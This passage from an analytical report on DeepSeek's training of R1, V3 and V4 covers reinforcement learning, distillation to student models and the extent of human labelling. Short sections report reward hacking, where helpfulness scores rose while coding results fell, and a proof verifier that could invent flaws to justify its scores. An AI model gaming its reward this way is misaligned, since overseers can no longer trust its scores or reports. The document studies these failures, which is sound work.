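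### The control on Qwen2-Math-7B

If V3-Base supplied much of the ability, the source of that ability matters. Some people suspected that the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained reasoning written by OpenAI's o1, and that reinforcement learning had simply led the model to use what it had learned from them.

DeepSeek answered with an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. On AIME 2025, whose problems were new, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

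The experiment shows that a base model need not have seen o1's reasoning for this kind of training to work. The base model's release date is public, so readers can check it without relying on DeepSeek. V3-Base's knowledge cutoff of July 2024 supports the same conclusion, but that date comes from DeepSeek. As indirect support, Kou and colleagues found that even the later Qwen2.5 base models almost never wrote "wait", which suggests that they had seen few long reasoning traces like o1's.

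It doesn't rule out help from earlier models. By August 2024, people had been posting ChatGPT's step-by-step solutions for well over a year, and developers of a mathematics model would probably collect them. DeepSeek says that Qwen2-Math-7B had not seen "any reasoning trajectory data", but this can be true only of o1-style traces. Liu and colleagues' point about chat-model data concerns the next version, Qwen2.5-Math, but Alibaba may well have done something similar before.

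The comparison also leaves out the base model's score before training, so one can't tell how much of the 22.3% came from training. A score of 22.3% is about seven problems out of 30, compared with R1-Zero's 23. The control makes it likely that reinforcement learning can substantially improve a model that has never seen o1's output, but not that such a model would have reached R1-Zero's level.

### Failures on small models

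DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, but neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. The method began to work when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and then 671 billion parameters, though at 32 billion it still did less well than fine-tuning on R1's answers. The company concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and recommended that others use large models.

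Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B was as small as the smaller of the two models that failed. Liu and colleagues later trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to score 43.3% on AIME 2024, using eight GPUs for 27 hours. Both Qwen models had been pre-trained on a great deal of mathematics.

Liu and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama-3.2-3B, a general-purpose model from Meta. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After the model had extra pre-training on mathematical web pages, reinforcement learning raised the average from 6.0% to 14.8%. When the extra pre-training also included questions joined to their answers, reinforcement learning raised it from almost zero to 20.7%.

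This is to be expected from how GRPO works. A model that never produces a correct answer has nothing to reinforce, and a model is more likely to produce a first correct answer if it is larger or has relevant pre-training. The $202,000 that DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero's reinforcement learning is therefore realistic only for a developer that already has a base model as good as V3-Base.

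## Fine-tuning on answers written by models

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but poor at most of what people want from a chatbot. DeepSeek turned its abilities into a usable product largely by fine-tuning V3-Base on answers written by models, then used the same answers to train much smaller models from other companies. Fine-tuning gives a model good answers to learn from, which R1-Zero had to find by trial and error, so the results show how much of an ability one model can pass to another through text alone.

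### The cold-start set

DeepSeek calls its first fine-tuning set "cold-start" data because it gives reinforcement learning a better starting point than a base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team gathered thousands of varied reasoning questions, had R1-Zero write several answers to each, and kept those that were correct and readable. A mathematics program compared each result with the reference answer, counting equivalent expressions as equal, and simple rules removed answers that repeated themselves or mixed languages.

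Annotators and a language model then restyled the traces, and people checked the results. R1-Zero usually gave only an answer after its reasoning, so DeepSeek had V3 add a short solution with the key steps. DeepSeek instructed V3 not to add reasoning that was missing from the trace. V3 also wrote brief answers to trivial sums, which kept those examples short.

DeepSeek says its main motive was to make a better product. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I", because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may make people trust the model too much, and says the vivid reasoning mainly reflects the company's engineering, not humanlike intelligence. The chatty self-questioning in R1's traces is therefore partly a style that DeepSeek chose.

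### The 800,000 examples

After fine-tuning V3-Base on the cold-start set, DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, adding a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the right language. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, this reward kept the language consistent throughout training, whereas the model increasingly mixed languages without it. The reward made little difference to performance in mathematics and slightly reduced it in coding, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability.

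The resulting model wrote the reasoning part of the main fine-tuning set, and DeepSeek selected the answers by rejection sampling. When simple rules could not check an answer, DeepSeek had V3 compare it with a reference answer. DeepSeek then removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 examples.

Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself, along with some software engineering. DeepSeek took many of them from V3's fine-tuning data. For some tasks, V3 also wrote a chain of thought to go before the answer, but not for greetings such as "hello". Human annotators checked these outputs for accuracy.

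| Subject | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The general examples make up 22% of R1's fine-tuning set but only 6% of its text, which is almost entirely mathematics and code.

DeepSeek used about 5,000 GPU-hours, which it values at $10,000, to create its fine-tuning data. That is just over a cent per example, excluding the cost of training the model that wrote the answers and paying the annotators.

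### R1's part in V3

V3 supplied much of the general data for R1, but V3 had already learned from an early version of R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains that the early model's answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted. To get concise answers with the same accuracy, DeepSeek trained an expert model for each domain, such as mathematics or code. Each problem appeared twice in the expert's fine-tuning data, once with an ordinary answer and once with R1's answer and an instruction to reflect and verify. After a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the expert's answers followed R1's patterns even without the instruction. The expert then generated answers for V3, and DeepSeek selected the good ones by rejection sampling.

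DeepSeek compared this data with short reasoning examples by training its older model V2.5 on each. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, while the average answer nearly doubled from 769 to 1,510 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 37.4% with answers only 9% longer. Longer answers may explain much of the gain in mathematics, but probably not the gain in programming.

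An early R1 helped train V3, and V3 then polished R1-Zero's traces, judged answers and supplied general examples for the finished R1. The two models did not improve each other unaided, because outside information entered at every stage through reference answers, program tests and annotators' corrections. R1's fine-tuning also started from V3-Base, not the finished V3, so V3 influenced R1 only through the data it wrote or judged. This exchange still makes the contributions hard to separate. For example, an annotator who corrected an answer for V3 also contributed to R1 if DeepSeek reused that answer.

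### What each stage contributed

DeepSeek tested three intermediate versions of R1, which it calls Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1: cold-start SFT | Dev2: first RL stage | Dev3: SFT on 800,000 examples | R1: second RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
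| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

Dev1 scores 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the cold-start set. DeepSeek made Dev1 by fine-tuning V3-Base, not by training R1-Zero further, so the lower score doesn't show that the restyled examples damaged the model. V3-Base had scored 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training. Fine-tuning it on thousands of generated examples raised the score to 59%, a gain 70% as large as the one R1-Zero made in 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Part of this gain probably came from learning to write at length and to present an answer properly. Even so, a new copy of the base model could quickly learn most of the good ways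 to reason that R1-Zero had found.

Dev3 is the best evidence in the table for the value of generated answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, notes that the second round of fine-tuning restarted from V3-Base. Dev3 is therefore V3-Base fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Dev2, which had been through reinforcement learning, wrote the reasoning examples. Dev3 scored slightly higher than Dev2 on AIME, CNMO, GPQA Diamond and Codeforces, and they were almost level on MATH-500 (95.4% against 95.9%).

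So training on the text transferred essentially all of the measured reasoning ability. Dev3 may have done slightly better than its teacher because DeepSeek had removed the teacher's wrong answers, though the wider range of questions could also have helped.

V3 has the same base model as Dev3 and was also trained on R1-style answers, but condensed ones. It scored 39.2% on AIME, half of Dev3's score. This suggests that long traces matter, but DeepSeek also limited V3 to 8,192 tokens per answer in its tests and allowed R1 four times as many.

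The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and included general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek describes the resulting gains in mathematics and code as marginal. That is fair for AIME, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any other stage. A contestant rated 283 points above another would be expected to finish ahead about 84% of the time.

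The AlpacaEval score rose in two steps of about 25 points each, one from the cold-start set and one from the final reinforcement learning. Much of the second gain presumably came from the preference rewards, given by a reward model trained on V3's judgements. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval, but human voters also liked R1, which suggests that DeepSeek had taught it more than how to please other models. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Gemini model four days after its release, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

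The table shows that fine-tuning on generated answers did very well at reproducing mathematical reasoning that a model already had and at improving its behaviour in conversation. It also shows that reinforcement learning first produced that reasoning, and further improved programming at the end.

### Smaller models as students

Dev3 had the same architecture and pre-training as its teacher, which may have made the teacher's reasoning unusually easy to copy. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family, on the same 800,000 examples and gave them no reinforcement learning afterwards.

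| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 759 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1481 |
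| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1691 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1633 |
| Dev2, which wrote the reasoning answers | 74.0% | 95.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 1687 |

Dev2 is a fairer comparison for these students than the finished R1, which people usually use, because Dev2 generated the reasoning traces they were trained on. The 32-billion-parameter student came within two points of Dev2 in mathematics and matched it on Codeforces, with about a twentieth of the parameters. It was almost nine points behind on GPQA Diamond, which requires a good deal of scientific knowledge.

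This difference is clearer in the smallest student, which solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. A small model can apparently learn to work through competition problems from a few hundred thousand examples, but it can't learn a large body of scientific knowledge that way.

The Llama 8B student did almost as well as the slightly smaller Qwen student. Liu and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning barely improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model until they gave it extra mathematical pre-training. The models differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but fine-tuning on a teacher's answers seems to depend less on what the student can already do than reinforcement learning does, since a student can learn from a correct solution it would never have found itself.

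DeepSeek tested this more directly with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. It trained one copy with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions for over 10,000 steps, and fine-tuned another on the 800,000 examples.

| Training of the Qwen 32B base model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote among 64 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
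| Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 83.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

A single answer from the fine-tuned copy was more accurate than a vote among 64 answers from the copy trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have done the reinforcement learning badly, because the second copy's result was close to that of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, which scored 50.0% on AIME.

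This experiment is a good test of whether a small model benefits more from a strong teacher than from its own trial and error, but it doesn't compare synthetic data with human data, since both copies learned from text that models had written. *DeepSeek-R1* says that students of a good teacher consistently outperform models trained directly on human-generated data, but neither copy trained on human solutions to the same problems. The 26-point gap on AIME measures what the stronger teacher added, and that teacher was built on a base model 20 times larger.

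### Independent reproductions

These results are more convincing because they don't come only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek didn't release the 800,000 examples, but anyone can download R1 and have it answer questions, and several groups have built their own datasets this way. The OpenThoughts project, a collaboration of universities and companies, used a public set of about a million examples to train a 32-billion-parameter model that matched DeepSeek's student of the same size.

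In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) report over 1,000 experiments that the project then ran to find out what makes such data good. In each one, they changed a single step of the process, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. They combined the best choices to produce a set of 1.2 million examples.

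The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's 7B student. It averaged 55.3% over 12 benchmarks, and the student averaged 42.9%. Some of this lead may come from how the models were tested. Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek reported 49.1% for the same model. If DeepSeek's figure is right, OpenThinker3-7B's 20-point lead on that test shrinks to less than five points. The two measurements of the student on AIME 2024 are much closer (51.3% and 55.5%), so the lead in mathematics looks real.

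OpenThinker3-7B received no reinforcement learning. Two other models in the comparison, AceReason-7B and Skywork-7B, were made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7B student, and they averaged 52.9% and 51.6%. DeepSeek had predicted that reinforcement learning could substantially improve its students, and it did so here. But better synthetic data improved a model of this size at least as much.

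#### The choice of teacher

QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 beat it by 8 to 23 points on three of the benchmarks. With code questions, for instance, the average score was 44.2% with QwQ-32B as the teacher and 42.3% with R1. The student of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, solved only 0.5% of the programming problems. It is unclear why the teachers differ so much. A smaller model may write solutions that are easier for a small student to imitate, or the format of the answers may matter more than their sophistication. In either case, a developer that wants to train a small reasoning model doesn't need the most capable teacher.

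#### Wrong answers in the data

DeepSeek discarded wrong answers, but Guha and colleagues found that this didn't help. They generated twice as many answers as they needed and tried various ways of choosing half of them. For mathematics, selecting at random gave an average of 41.6%, and keeping the answers that a GPT model judged correct gave 40.0%. No filter in any subject beat using all the answers by enough to justify the smaller dataset, so they left the answers in the final dataset unfiltered.

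A model that trains on its own answers needs a check on them to learn anything new, but a student with a stronger teacher doesn't. When a 7-billion-parameter model learns from a much stronger one, nearly every reasoning trace contains something new to it, including traces that go wrong near the end. Discarding wrong answers also tends to remove the hardest questions, because the teacher fails on those most often. DeepSeek's filtering probably helped Dev3, which had the same base model as its teacher, more than it helped the small students.

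#### Questions written by models

R1's reasoning data relied on questions with known answers, and people wrote most of those questions. Guha and colleagues compared dozens of human and synthetic sources of questions and found no clear pattern in which kind worked better. Training on one set of model-written mathematics questions gave an average score of 58.8% on mathematics benchmarks, and training on a human-written set gave 58.5%.

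The mathematics questions, which account for 850,000 of the 1.2 million examples, all come from the model-written set. Most of the dataset therefore consists of questions written by one model and answers written by another, and nobody checked whether the answers were right. This comes close to the strictest definition of synthetic data, which R1's own data hardly met. People still contributed indirectly, because they wrote the text and answer keys that those models had learned from.

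Using one or two good sources also worked better than using many. The average score was 41.3% with two sources of programming questions and 36.4% with 16. Collecting several answers to each question made up for the lack of variety. The final set has about 75,000 questions with 16 answers to each.

#### How many examples are enough

Other projects instead looked for the smallest set that would work. The best known, s1 and LIMO, fine-tuned models on detailed solutions to around 1,000 carefully selected difficult questions. Their results drew attention because so little data produced such a large improvement. DeepSeek's cold-start set, only a few times larger, had a similar effect on V3-Base.

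A small student keeps improving with more data. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 46% on the three mathematics benchmarks that Guha and colleagues used during development. It reached 66% after fine-tuning on their best 31,600 mathematics examples, and OpenThinker3-7B, which was fine-tuned on 38 times as many examples across all subjects, reached 84%. They also switched the teacher from R1 to QwQ-32B along the way, but that made only a small difference in their other tests. When they fine-tuned the same 7B model on each dataset, theirs worked better than s1's and LIMO's.

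These findings are consistent if a few thousand examples can bring out reasoning that a strong base model can nearly do already, while a weaker model has to learn the reasoning methods. That would also explain why Cai and colleagues could restart progress in reinforcement learning with only about 60 traces from a teacher model.

More data did not improve every result. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, OpenThinker3-7B scored 10.2%, slightly below the 12.7% scored by the model it started from.

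### On-policy distillation in V4

By 2026, DeepSeek had many capable teacher models of its own and needed a way to combine them. For V3.2, it had trained one model by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company replaced this stage completely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. DeepSeek also used separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, so that the final model could answer quickly or think at length.

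A student fine-tuned on saved answers sees only text that the teacher wrote, so it gets no practice in recovering from mistakes that the teacher would never make. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself, so the teacher's corrections also cover what comes after a mistake. The student gets far more feedback than in reinforcement learning, where a 10,000-token answer would typically earn a single reward, because the teacher corrects each of the 10,000 tokens.

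The quantity that training reduces is

L = Σ wᵢ D(p ‖ qᵢ),

where p stands for the student's probabilities, qᵢ for those of specialist i, and wᵢ for the weight that DeepSeek gives that specialist. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At a single position it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(k) log [p(k) / q(k)],

summed over every token k in the vocabulary. This version is called the reverse divergence because the student's probabilities do the weighting. In the older method of Hinton and colleagues, the teacher's do, which amounts to reducing D(q ‖ p), the forward divergence.

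Suppose tokens A and B begin two equally good solutions and token C is an error. Two possible students then compare as follows:

| | A | B | C (error) | Reverse divergence | Forward divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | | |
| Student 1 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.68 | 2.75 |
| Student 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.22 |

The forward divergence is lower for Student 2, which gives both good solutions but makes the error one time in five. Student 1 has the lower reverse divergence because it rarely makes the error, even though it almost never gives one of the good solutions. One bad step in a long answer can ruin everything after it, so reliability is usually worth some loss of variety.

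Many developers simplify the calculation by comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities only for the token the student chose. DeepSeek found that this was too noisy and tended to make training unstable, so it compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, which has over 100,000. Storing that many probabilities for every position and every teacher would take an enormous amount of space, so DeepSeek stores the inputs to each teacher's last layer, which are much smaller, and recalculates the probabilities from them when needed.

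DeepSeek says that on-policy distillation largely avoids the performance loss that often occurs when developers average several models' parameters or train one model on mixed tasks. V4's benchmark scores can't confirm this on their own, because V4 also differs from V3.2 in architecture, size and pre-training data.

### How well students generalise

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested the method under controlled conditions. Using the same artificial arithmetic problems as Zhang and colleagues, they pre-trained a 100-million-parameter model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. A teacher made from this model then learned to solve problems with 11 to 14 operations through reinforcement learning, and a student made from the same model learned from the teacher.

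On problems with 11 to 14 operations, the student achieved 93–96% of the teacher's improvement over the starting model. On harder problems, with 15 to 17 operations, it achieved 76–86%. The teacher's improvement extended beyond the problems it was trained on, and the student gained most of that improvement too.

The results on real tasks were worse. Wang and colleagues started both the student and its specialist teachers from Qwen3-8B, and trained on three sets of mathematics problems. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on the benchmarks closest to the training data, but on harder competition problems they scored 8.6 points below the starting model. Combining several teachers increased the drop to 11.2 points, though reinforcement learning on the same mixture of data caused a larger drop of 15.7 points.

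Some of this is unsurprising given how the paper chose the harder benchmarks. It counted a benchmark as close to the training data if every specialist kept at least 97% of the starting model's score on it, and as outside the data otherwise. So on each outside benchmark, at least one of these teachers had lost more than 3% of the starting model's score, and one would expect a student to copy some of that decline.

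In a second experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which was generally better than the starting model, including on the harder problems. The student reached 99% of the teacher's score on the easier benchmarks but fell 3 points below its own starting score on the harder ones. A better teacher did not prevent this decline when the training questions covered only a narrow range.

Students also had trouble combining skills. A student that learned programming from one teacher and how to handle long documents from another improved at both, but not at programming tasks that involved long documents. Across three such pairs of skills, students scored 18–24% below the best teacher on the combined task.

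These experiments don't show that V4 has the same problems. Qwen3-8B already averaged about 79% on the harder mathematics benchmarks before the extra training, so training it on easier problems could lower its scores a lot but raise them only a little. Wang and colleagues found that the losses disappeared when they improved both the teacher and the coverage of the data, and DeepSeek uses stronger specialists and presumably a much wider range of prompts. Mixing in training to preserve the original model's behaviour also helped. But the results suggest why a model could do very well on the kinds of tasks its developer trained it on and less well on unfamiliar ones, which is the pattern in CAISI's tests of V4-Pro.

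### What a capable teacher makes possible

Once a capable reasoning model exists, its answers are enough to teach another model to reason. Dev3 shows this for a model of the same size, the Qwen and Llama students show it for smaller ones, and OpenThoughts shows that it works without DeepSeek's involvement. None of these models needed solutions written by people. This strongly supports the weak version of Premise 2, at least in mathematics and programming.

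The generated answers may not have replaced any human-written data. The average mathematics example in R1's set is about 6,000 tokens long, or roughly 4,500 words, and includes the false starts and checks that human solutions usually leave out. If each example took a person two hours to write, 600,000 of them would take 600 years of full-time work. No developer would have paid for that, so the generated traces are better described as a new kind of training material than as a cheap substitute for human solutions.

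The low price of the traces also depends on DeepSeek having paid more to train the model that wrote them. DeepSeek used 20 times as many GPU-hours on R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as on generating the fine-tuning data, and far more on pre-training V3-Base. A developer that downloads R1 gets its teacher without paying for any of this, which makes Premise 4 true for small reasoning models. But the developer would not necessarily catch up with the frontier this way. None of DeepSeek's six student models beat the finished R1 on any of the benchmarks in their comparison, and DeepSeek concluded that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

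## How much human labelling remained

DeepSeek's student models learned to reason without any solutions written by people, but human labellers also judge answers, set tasks and write tests to check the answers. DeepSeek has given much of this work to models, and in early 2025 Fortune named the removal of human evaluators as the company's big innovation in reinforcement learning. However, DeepSeek has never claimed to do without people entirely.

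### Rating answers for R1

InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. For R1, V3 judged the answers instead. *DeepSeek-R1* includes V3's instructions, which told it to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, correct any mistakes, and choose one of five verdicts, ranging from A is significantly better to B is significantly better.

V3 judged each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept the pair only if the average difference exceeded 1. DeepSeek doesn't give the numerical scale. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "significantly better" as 2, DeepSeek would have discarded a pair with four verdicts of "slightly better", because they average exactly 1. The reward model therefore learned mostly from clear differences. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer long answers.

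The 66,000 remaining pairs represent 264,000 verdicts, or four per pair. If a person spent five minutes judging each pair once, the work would take 5,500 hours, or about three years for one full-time employee. At $50 an hour, that would cost $275,000, close to the $294,000 that DeepSeek reports for all of R1's computing after pre-training. The saving is considerable for a small company but trivial relative to a frontier developer's budget.

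According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used V3's own votes as training feedback on general questions whose answers a program couldn't check. This follows constitutional AI, an approach in which a model judges answers against written principles. People still choose the principles, but a page of them can replace thousands of individual ratings.

DeepSeek doesn't compare V3's choices with human choices on the same pairs in its description of the preference data. R1's high ranking on Chatbot Arena suggests that V3's choices were close enough to those of human users, at least for the questions they ask there.

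### Safety labels

R1's training used a separate reward model for safety. To train it, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each marked "safe" or "unsafe" according to the company's guidelines. It scored responses one at a time instead of comparing pairs, and it scored the reasoning trace as well as the final answer, while the helpfulness model scored only the final answer.

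DeepSeek names V3 as the judge of helpfulness, but it doesn't say whether people labelled the responses in the safety data, a model did, or people checked a model's labels. The paper credits two researchers with leading data labelling for the whole project, so some labelling took place, but it doesn't specify which data was labelled.

If people marked all 106,000 responses, R1 used over three times as many human-judged prompts as InstructGPT's reward model, and claims that DeepSeek removed human evaluators are wrong. The work would still have been modest, because a yes-or-no label can be quick. At one minute each, the labels would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person, though long reasoning traces would take longer to read.

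### Reward hacking

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, but they probably had a large effect. In the final stage, R1 gained 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard, two tests in which GPT-4 judges general answers. DeepSeek kept this training short because more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits faults in the scoring. This happened when helpfulness scores rose while Codeforces results fell.

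GRPO can amplify a small bias in the reward model. Suppose 16 answers to a question are equally good, but the reward model gives an extra 0.1 to the eight that sound more confident. The standard deviation of the scores is then 0.05, and each score is 0.05 from the mean. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the confident answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if eight answers to a mathematics problem were right and eight were wrong. In practice, scores also vary with the quality of the answers, which dilutes the effect, but a slight bias can still determine what the model learns when the answers are otherwise hard to tell apart.

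Human ratings might not have solved this, because a reward model trained on them would also only approximate the raters' judgement. The 400-step limit is therefore evidence against relying on learned reward models for long, but not evidence that V3 rated answers worse than people would have.

DeepSeek says that for tasks where it had no reliable signal, it used human annotation to create supervised data for R1 and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. Writing is its main example. Annotators also restyled reasoning traces and checked the general examples for accuracy. The popular account of R1 overgeneralised from R1-Zero's training on mathematics to the whole product.

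### Teaching a model to mark proofs

DeepSeek had excluded mathematical proofs from R1's training because they were too hard to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how the company later trained a model to check them, and shows how the human role in that work shrank.

The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The team then trained a verifier by reinforcement learning to predict these scores. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the reward was

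1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the verifier used the right format.

When a proof was flawed, the verifier could still earn this reward by giving the correct score and inventing a flaw to justify it. Experts therefore scored the verifier's written analyses too, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the alleged flaws existed. Including the meta-verifier's assessment in the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, while the verifier's proof scores stayed just as accurate.

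As the proofs became harder, marking them by hand took longer. The team first had the verifier produce several analyses of each proof to help the experts, and then noticed that it could automate most of the experts' work. If one analysis has a 30% chance of finding a real flaw, eight independent analyses have a 94% chance of finding it. The meta-verifier can then confirm the flaw, which is easier than finding it. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or full marks if no analysis found a genuine flaw. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

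In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure. Using a lot of computation on each problem, the finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked those proofs, so the score doesn't depend on the verifier used to train the model.

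This is good evidence that a limited amount of expert labelling can train a judge that then works without experts. The method may not work as well outside mathematics, because people can usually confirm a gap in a proof once someone points it out, but it is much harder to confirm that an essay is dull.

### V4 as its own judge

For V4, DeepSeek tried to extend this kind of judging to tasks that are hard to verify. It used a generative reward model, which writes an evaluation of each answer guided by a rubric, or list of criteria, whereas a conventional reward model produces only a number. The criteria for a letter of complaint, for example, might be that it identifies the product, requests a specific remedy and stays polite. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes an earlier version, with a separate rubric for each prompt.

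In V4, the model being trained is also the judge, which is new. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train both the model's answers and its judging, and argues that this lets the model use its reasoning ability when it evaluates. This is plausible, since a model that works through a legal question before marking an answer should find more errors than one that gives a score immediately. The judge also improves along with the answers it marks.

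The model may overlook the same faults when judging as when writing. Self-judging can go badly wrong without an outside reference, as it did when Li and colleagues' judge retrained on its own verdicts until it rejected nearly everything. Human annotations presumably provide that reference for V4.

*DeepSeek-V4* claims superior performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The passage doesn't give the number of annotations, so "minimal" could mean 500 labels or 50,000. It also doesn't identify who wrote the rubrics, and it reports no experiment comparing this method with a conventional reward model or with a larger set of human labels.

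The finished model's performance is indirect evidence. In DeepSeek's internal evaluation of practical Chinese writing, such as reports and emails, V4-Pro won 63% of 3,170 comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost 34%. In creative writing, it won 77% of 2,837 comparisons on quality. On a smaller set of prompts with complicated instructions or several turns, it won 90 comparisons with Claude Opus 4.5 and lost 102, a difference that could be due to chance. V4 evidently writes well in Chinese, but it has a larger base model and better data than its predecessors, so these results don't show how much the new judge contributed. They also don't show how many human labels the judge needed.

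### Tests for programming problems

A programming problem is useful for reinforcement learning only if its tests catch wrong solutions, because otherwise training rewards bad programs. Contest organisers put a lot of work into their tests but often keep them private, so DeepSeek had its V2.5 model write programs to generate new tests for R1's contest problems.

DeepSeek asked for large random inputs and for inputs designed to break a careless solution. One example in the instructions is a problem about counting certain substrings of a word. A program that examines every substring works on a short word but would exceed the time limit on a word of 100,000 letters, which has about 5 billion substrings. Another generator produces a single letter repeated thousands of times, an unusual case that can expose a bad shortcut.

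DeepSeek filtered these tests using past submissions, which served as labelled data even though the people who wrote them were only trying to solve contest problems. DeepSeek did not have to pay people to write tests, but the method relies on a public record of right and wrong solutions, which newly invented problems lack.

### Tasks for agents

People had written most of the problems in R1's reinforcement learning. Agents need a different kind of task, with tools to use and an environment that responds to them, and there is no large stock of these in old exams. For V3.2, DeepSeek produced about 85,000 tasks of four kinds:

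| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
| General tasks with tools | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

Models wrote 64% of the prompts, but only 5% of the tasks took place in generated environments. DeepSeek did not draw these prompts from real conversations with users.

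#### Software tasks

The software tasks depend most on human work, because programmers had already supplied the problems, the fixes and the tests. DeepSeek began with millions of problems reported on GitHub and the code changes made in response. It used rules and a language model to select cases with a clear description, a correct fix and tests. An agent then did the tedious work of setting up tens of thousands of projects and ran their tests with the human fix applied. DeepSeek accepted a setup only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail.

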